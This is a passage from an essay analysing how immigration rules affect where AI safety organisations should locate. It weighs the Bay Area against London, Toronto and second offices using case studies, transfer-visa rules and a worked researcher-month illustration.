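5. Hiring them is worth more than what the organisation loses by moving away from AI companies, funders and colleagues.

If any of the five is false, the organisation should probably choose its home on other grounds.

### Finding candidates abroad

About half of MATS fellows are international, so some good candidates clearly live outside California. Identifying them is harder, because small organisations tend to hire people they have already worked with, most of whom they met in Berkeley or London. An organisation that moved to Toronto could get permits for researchers from Lagos or São Paulo but might not know whom to hire.

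Supporters of a move can reply that visa rules partly determined who those acquaintances were, because someone who couldn't get into a fellowship never met the hiring managers. That seems right, but it also means that the benefits of a move would come slowly unless the organisation ran paid trials or its own fellowship.

### Working in one office

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that studies how conflicts between advanced AI systems could cause suffering, moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in 2019 to attract and keep staff and to work with researchers in London and Oxford, according to its *Our plans for 2020*. The team of six gave up free office space and accepted much higher living costs. The organisation had also studied what makes research groups successful and concluded that its researchers should work closer together. Yet Jesse Clifton, the main author of its technical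 research agenda, worked for it part-time while studying for a doctorate in North Carolina.

One group that rents desks at LISA, a shared office in London, says in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that it met its first full-time research hire in the office, and that other members could introduce it to people in government and at AI companies. LISA chose which testimonials to publish, so other members may have gained less.

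Jones, an Anthropic engineer, described an early company rule that staff should spend at least 25% of their time in San Francisco. Jones wrote that this "certainly loses us some talent", but the company thought the benefit to its culture was worth it. Most of the friction with remote staff came from time zone differences.

This evidence weakens the case for moving, because the more researchers gain from sitting near each other, the more an organisation loses by leaving the largest group of them. The case is strongest if being near teammates matters a great deal and being near other organisations matters little. That might be true of a team running one large experiment, but it wouldn't be true of a policy group that depends on meeting officials.

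### Who can't get into the Bay Area

The number of candidates an organisation loses by locating in the Bay Area depends on its legal form and the candidates' nationalities. A research nonprofit is exempt from the H-1B lottery but not from the entry ban.

In 2020, someone who had helped revive LessWrong, a web forum where many safety researchers post, thought that two of its six core team members were American and that the other four were in the United States on visas. This person was unsure what to conclude. Four foreigners had got in, which suggests that the rules weren't so strict, but the team might have had even more good people to choose from if the field had grown up around Oxford instead.

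Counts of this kind also miss people who never apply. In *How important is it to immigrate to USA*, someone working in medicine asks whether to stay in that career for five more years to secure American permanent residence before starting work on AI risk. They guess that living in the United States might multiply their impact by three, or even ten. If they stay in medicine, the field could lose five years of their work without any visa office recording a refusal.

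Visa rules are a serious obstacle for AI companies and for people of some nationalities, but a much smaller one for a Berkeley research nonprofit that hires people with good degrees.

### Whether another country would admit them

A country can be open to some candidates and closed to others. Asha would find it easier to join an organisation in London than one in San Francisco, but every American on the team would need a British visa. Openness also depends on pay. In an advertisement for operations staff, 80,000 Hours said it could sponsor visas for jobs in Britain but couldn't guarantee them in the United States. But the lowest starting salary it expected, £41,000, would now be £700 below the standard British salary floor for a work visa.

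Mozilla moved its annual festival from London to Amsterdam after nine years, partly because its guests found British visas harder to get each year. LISA's founders, however, listed Britain's immigration rules among London's advantages. Both views could be right, because festival guests and salaried researchers apply under different rules. An organisation that mainly runs workshops should look at visitor visas before work permits.

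Rules can also change soon after an organisation moves. When the Center on Long-Term Risk arrived in London, an EU citizen recruited from Berlin needed no visa, but from January 2021 a new recruit in the same position needed one. Britain now plans to double the standard wait for settlement, so a group that signs a long lease because of today's rules is taking a risk.

### What distance costs

In *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, an online debate about starting new projects on the American east coast, one participant objected that they would give up living near the densest concentration of other organisations, "especially funders". Funders do sometimes support work far away. In March 2025 the American funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,268,000 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, or LISA (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). But LISA already housed several established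 groups in a large cluster, so a new organisation in Prague or Toronto shouldn't expect similar support.

Being outside the United States also makes access to American models less secure. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials saw "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. By October the British AI minister could say that the UK AI Security Institute would keep its early access to new models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*), but a small charity has no minister to negotiate for it.

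### MIRI's search for a new home

The idea of leaving the United States is about ten years old. *Our community should relocate to a country other than the US* (alexei, 2016) listed proposals to move to Japan or Iceland, along with claims about lighter regulation and the benefits of living close together.

In 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit and one of the oldest groups in the field, seriously considered moving to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the United States. The Toronto area and New Hampshire were among the leading options. Ease of immigration was one of its criteria, along with hiring, organising visits, governance, living costs, air quality, daylight and the risk of nuclear attack.

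A MIRI employee who summarised the debate in a personal capacity recommended staying. The employee estimated that the Bay Area's "rationalist" community, a social network that overlaps with AI safety, had at least 400 members, but could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. If the community had to leave the country, the employee favoured Oxford, but admitted not knowing how hard it would be for Americans or EU citizens to get work there, which suggests that immigration was not the employee's first consideration.

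One commenter ranked visas and living costs above all other factors combined. But this person had moved from the Bay Area to Las Vegas because their girlfriend needed to stay in the United States. For a couple in that position, immigration law is a reason not to move to a more open country.

By 2021 MIRI had spent hundreds of hours on the search and had a list of about 30 places, all in the United States. The favourites were near Bellingham, Washington, and Peekskill, New York, where it had found possible sites for a campus. It most wanted a place where researchers could think clearly. An Open Philanthropy employee, also speaking personally, warned that both towns were too far from a major city and would put off candidates whose partners needed jobs.

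MIRI stayed in the end because it had become less sure of its research strategy and didn't want to take on the large cost of moving based on a guess about what it would look like two to five years later. It also expected some staff to live and work elsewhere. Jones later cited the episode as a failed attempt to shift where talented people gather, and thought MIRI's chances had been better than most.

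Immigration law seems to have had little influence on the decision. Most people in the debate already lived in the United States or could move there, and the researchers who would have gained most from a Canadian office were probably not taking part.

### The growth of London

LISA's founders wanted to build up a second centre alongside the Bay Area. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues opened the office in September 2023 and argued that London was the only other city where all the major AI companies had offices. They also thought many researchers and engineers wanted to work on safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. They considered British immigration rules more favourable than American ones, and said this was a particular reason MATS and other programmes brought regular cohorts to London. Easier immigration rules are useful in London because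 the city also has employers who can offer jobs.

A Swiss group later moved its research fellowship to London, mainly because fewer people worked on catastrophic risks in Switzerland. Free movement lets EU citizens work in Switzerland but no longer in Britain, so for most Europeans the fellowship moved to a less open country. The organisers evidently thought that being near more colleagues mattered more than easier immigration, even though they expected fellows and mentors to meet mostly online.

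The American AI companies' expansion in 2026 was much larger. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of the year, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, according to Constantin's *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (2026). Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London in February and gave British talent as a key reason for investing. OpenAI faces strong competition for that talent from Google DeepMind, which employs about 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*.

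OpenAI had about 200 London staff of all kinds when it announced its permanent office there. The office has room for 544 and should open in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 200 London staff in April, including about 60 AI safety researchers. That is ten times the size of the Center on Long-Term Risk's team when it moved to London.

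Neither company seems to have given visas as a reason. *Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion* quotes an Anthropic executive on customers, institutions and skilled staff. It adds that British officials reportedly encouraged the company to expand after it fell out with the US administration. Constantin quotes a manager at British Land, a property company with an interest in promoting London, as saying that the boom is "all about talent". Foreigners who can't get American visas may be part of that talent, but a company in a dispute with the US government would have good reason not to say so.

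Safety organisations also open offices in countries with stricter immigration rules. The British government's AI Security Institute opened one in San Francisco to hire more people and work with American researchers (UK AI Security Institute, *Announcing our San Francisco office*). Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, planned to open a Washington office in June 2026 because of growing interest from the US government (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). GovAI also wants a larger presence in Washington. FAR.AI, an American nonprofit, chose Singapore for its first office abroad to work with partners in Asia (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, 2026). The reasons they gave concerned colleagues, recruits and officials, and none of the organisations mentioned easier visas.

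### A second office

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their San Francisco headquarters when they expanded in London, and a smaller organisation can do the same. In one recruitment round, Apollo Research advertised every role in both London and San Francisco, with visa sponsorship, so a candidate who couldn't get permission to work in one country could try the other.

The disadvantage is extra administration. The organisation needs a registered branch or a new legal entity, a second payroll, local contracts and, in Britain, a sponsor licence. Apollo Research advertised for its first full-time legal employee to cover British, American and EU law. In a group of eight, such a hire would be a large share of the staff.

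The research can suffer too. Two teams may diverge or repeat each other's work. Each office also needs someone senior to supervise new recruits, and senior people are already short of time.

### Transfer visas

An employer may be able to transfer someone who has worked at its foreign office for a while. The American transfer visa, the L-1, has no annual limit, lottery or degree requirement, and the holder's spouse can work. Other countries have similar permits.

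| Permit | Earlier work for the organisation abroad | Usual longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| US L-1 | 1 year in the past 3 | 7 years for managers, 5 for specialists |
| UK Senior or Specialist Worker | 1 year, except for high earners | 5 years in any 6 |
| EU intra-corporate transfer permit | 3 to 12 months, depending on the country | 3 years, or 1 for trainees |
| Canadian intra-company transfer | 1 year in the past 3 | 7 years for managers, 5 for specialists |

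Suppose a candidate loses the H-1B lottery in March 2027 and starts at the company's London office in June. The company could apply to transfer them in June 2028. If it waited for the next lottery instead, the candidate could start in San Francisco in October 2028 at the earliest, and only if they won.

The employer must show that the person is a manager or has specialised knowledge of the employer's own products or methods. General skill in machine learning isn't enough. A researcher who has spent a year on the company's unreleased models might qualify, but the employer would have to explain in the petition what that researcher knows that other good researchers don't.

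Nonprofits face an extra difficulty because the two offices must belong to the same organisation or have common ownership or control, and a charity has no owners. The simplest arrangement is for the foreign office to be a branch of the same legal entity. Two separate charities would need to prove that one controls the other, for example through its power to appoint the board.

Transfers into Britain are less attractive. The Home Office set the general salary floor for the transfer route at £52,500 in July 2025, well above the Skilled Worker floor, and the route doesn't lead to settlement. An American nonprofit that wants to send a researcher to London permanently would usually do better with a Skilled Worker visa.

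### Remote staff and employers of record

Leaving people where they are is often cheapest. Someone who works for an American organisation entirely from abroad needs permission to work in the country where they live, which citizens of that country already have, but doesn't need American work authorisation.

Tax and employment law still apply. Sourcegraph's *Moving and relocation*, part of the software company's staff handbook, requires employees who move to another country to give at least 30 days' notice, be eligible to work there and agree a new contract or other arrangement. The employer may have to register for payroll taxes in that country. If the employee signs deals on its behalf, the local tax authority may treat the employer as doing business there.

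Many small groups pay people abroad as contractors to avoid this. That is risky if the person works full-time under one manager, because the authorities may treat them as an employee and demand unpaid taxes and benefits.

An employer of record can take over much of this work. The company legally employs someone in their own country and runs the payroll, while the client directs their work and pays a fee, often several hundred dollars a month. Fox and colleagues planned to offer this service at LISA. The service doesn't by itself get anyone into another country. Canada's Global Talent Stream excludes staffing agencies, and a year with an employer of record may not count towards an L-1, because that company isn't part of the client's organisation.

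Remote staff miss the informal conversations that make an office useful, and they may not get access to computers or models that an AI company keeps under tight security. Time zones can also limit contact with the team. If everyone works from nine to five local time, San Francisco shares no working hours with London, five with Toronto and all eight with Vancouver. 80,000 Hours considers this overlap when assessing remote candidates. If Jones is right that time zones cause most of the friction, a Bay Area group that wants an office in a more open country has reason to consider Vancouver as well as London, even though London has the AI companies.

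### An illustration with twenty job offers

These figures are assumed, to illustrate the trade-off. A research nonprofit that could locate in the Bay Area or London makes twenty offers on the same day and counts the researcher-months it gets over the next two years. Ten candidates can start at once in either city, and the other ten need a visa in both. In the Bay Area, seven of those ten get a visa and start after six months. In London, nine get one and start after three months.

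| | Bay Area | London |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who need no visa | 10 × 24 = 240 | 10 × 24 = 240 |
| Candidates who need a visa | 7 × 18 = 126 | 9 × 21 = 189 |
| **Researcher-months in two years** | **366** | **429** |

London provides 63 more researcher-months, a gain of 17%. Now suppose that distance from AI companies, funders and colleagues reduces the productivity of everyone in London by a fraction *d*. The two cities are equally good when

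429 × (1 − *d*) = 366,

so *d* = 1 − 366/429, or 14.7%. That is just under six hours of a 40-hour week. If distance costs more than this, the nonprofit should choose the Bay Area.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as three changes show.

- **A company makes the offers.** It has to use the H-1B lottery, so only five of the ten get a visa in the Bay Area. They wait a year on average, because the time from offer to start date ranges from about six months to eighteen.
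- **Runners-up fill the empty posts.** In both cities they need no visa, start after six months and are 80% as productive as the first choice.
- **The ten who need no visa are Americans in California.** Two refuse to move to London. The other eight need British visas and start after three months.

| Change | Bay Area | London | Productivity loss that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 366 | 429 | 14.7% |
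| A company makes the offers | 300 | 429 | 30.1% |
| Runners-up fill the empty posts | 409 | 443 | 7.7% |
| The other ten are Americans | 366 | 357 | None needed, since London is already behind |

An AI company therefore has a much stronger reason to hire in London than a research nonprofit does. The gain also shrinks by about half if a good runner-up is available. So the argument for moving is strongest for rare skills, where the next-best candidate would be much worse or doesn't exist.

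The figures for American candidates suggest that founding an organisation in London is easier than moving one there. An existing organisation could also lose staff by moving. The original gain of 63 researcher-months equals 2.6 people working for two years, so the nonprofit would be worse off if three current employees left because of the move.

A second office does better than a full move on the original figures. The nonprofit could keep the ten people who need no visa in the Bay Area and employ the other nine in London, so that distance affects only those nine. The nonprofit would break even if their productivity loss, *d*, were 33.3%, since 189 × (1 − *d*) would then equal 126. If running the London office cost as much as employing one researcher for two years, the break-even loss would fall to 20.6%, still above the 14.7% for a full move. Both second-office figures assume that the Bay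 Area team loses no productivity from having nearly half the staff eight hours ahead.

Nobody seems to have measured how much productivity a safety organisation loses through distance, so these break-even figures can't settle the question for a real group. A nonprofit could roughly estimate its own loss by sending one team to work from a shared office such as LISA for a few months before signing a lease.

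### Results for the four researchers

A Berkeley research nonprofit has little reason to move in order to hire Asha, because it can sponsor her without the H-1B lottery. If an AI company offers her a job instead and she loses the lottery, she could start in its London office and ask for an L-1 transfer after a year.

Bruno could work remotely from Brazil without a visa, but his six-month stipend wouldn't qualify him for an L-1 because it is too short and probably doesn't count as employment.

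Clara could work from Germany for an American employer. If she has no degree, the L-1 may be her best way into the United States, since it doesn't require one. After a year she would need to show specialised knowledge of the company's own security systems.

Darya can't transfer to the United States while the entry ban lasts. A Berkeley nonprofit could still employ her in Toronto through an employer of record once she has her Canadian post-graduation work permit. For her to work alongside colleagues in person, it needs an office in Canada or another country that will admit her.
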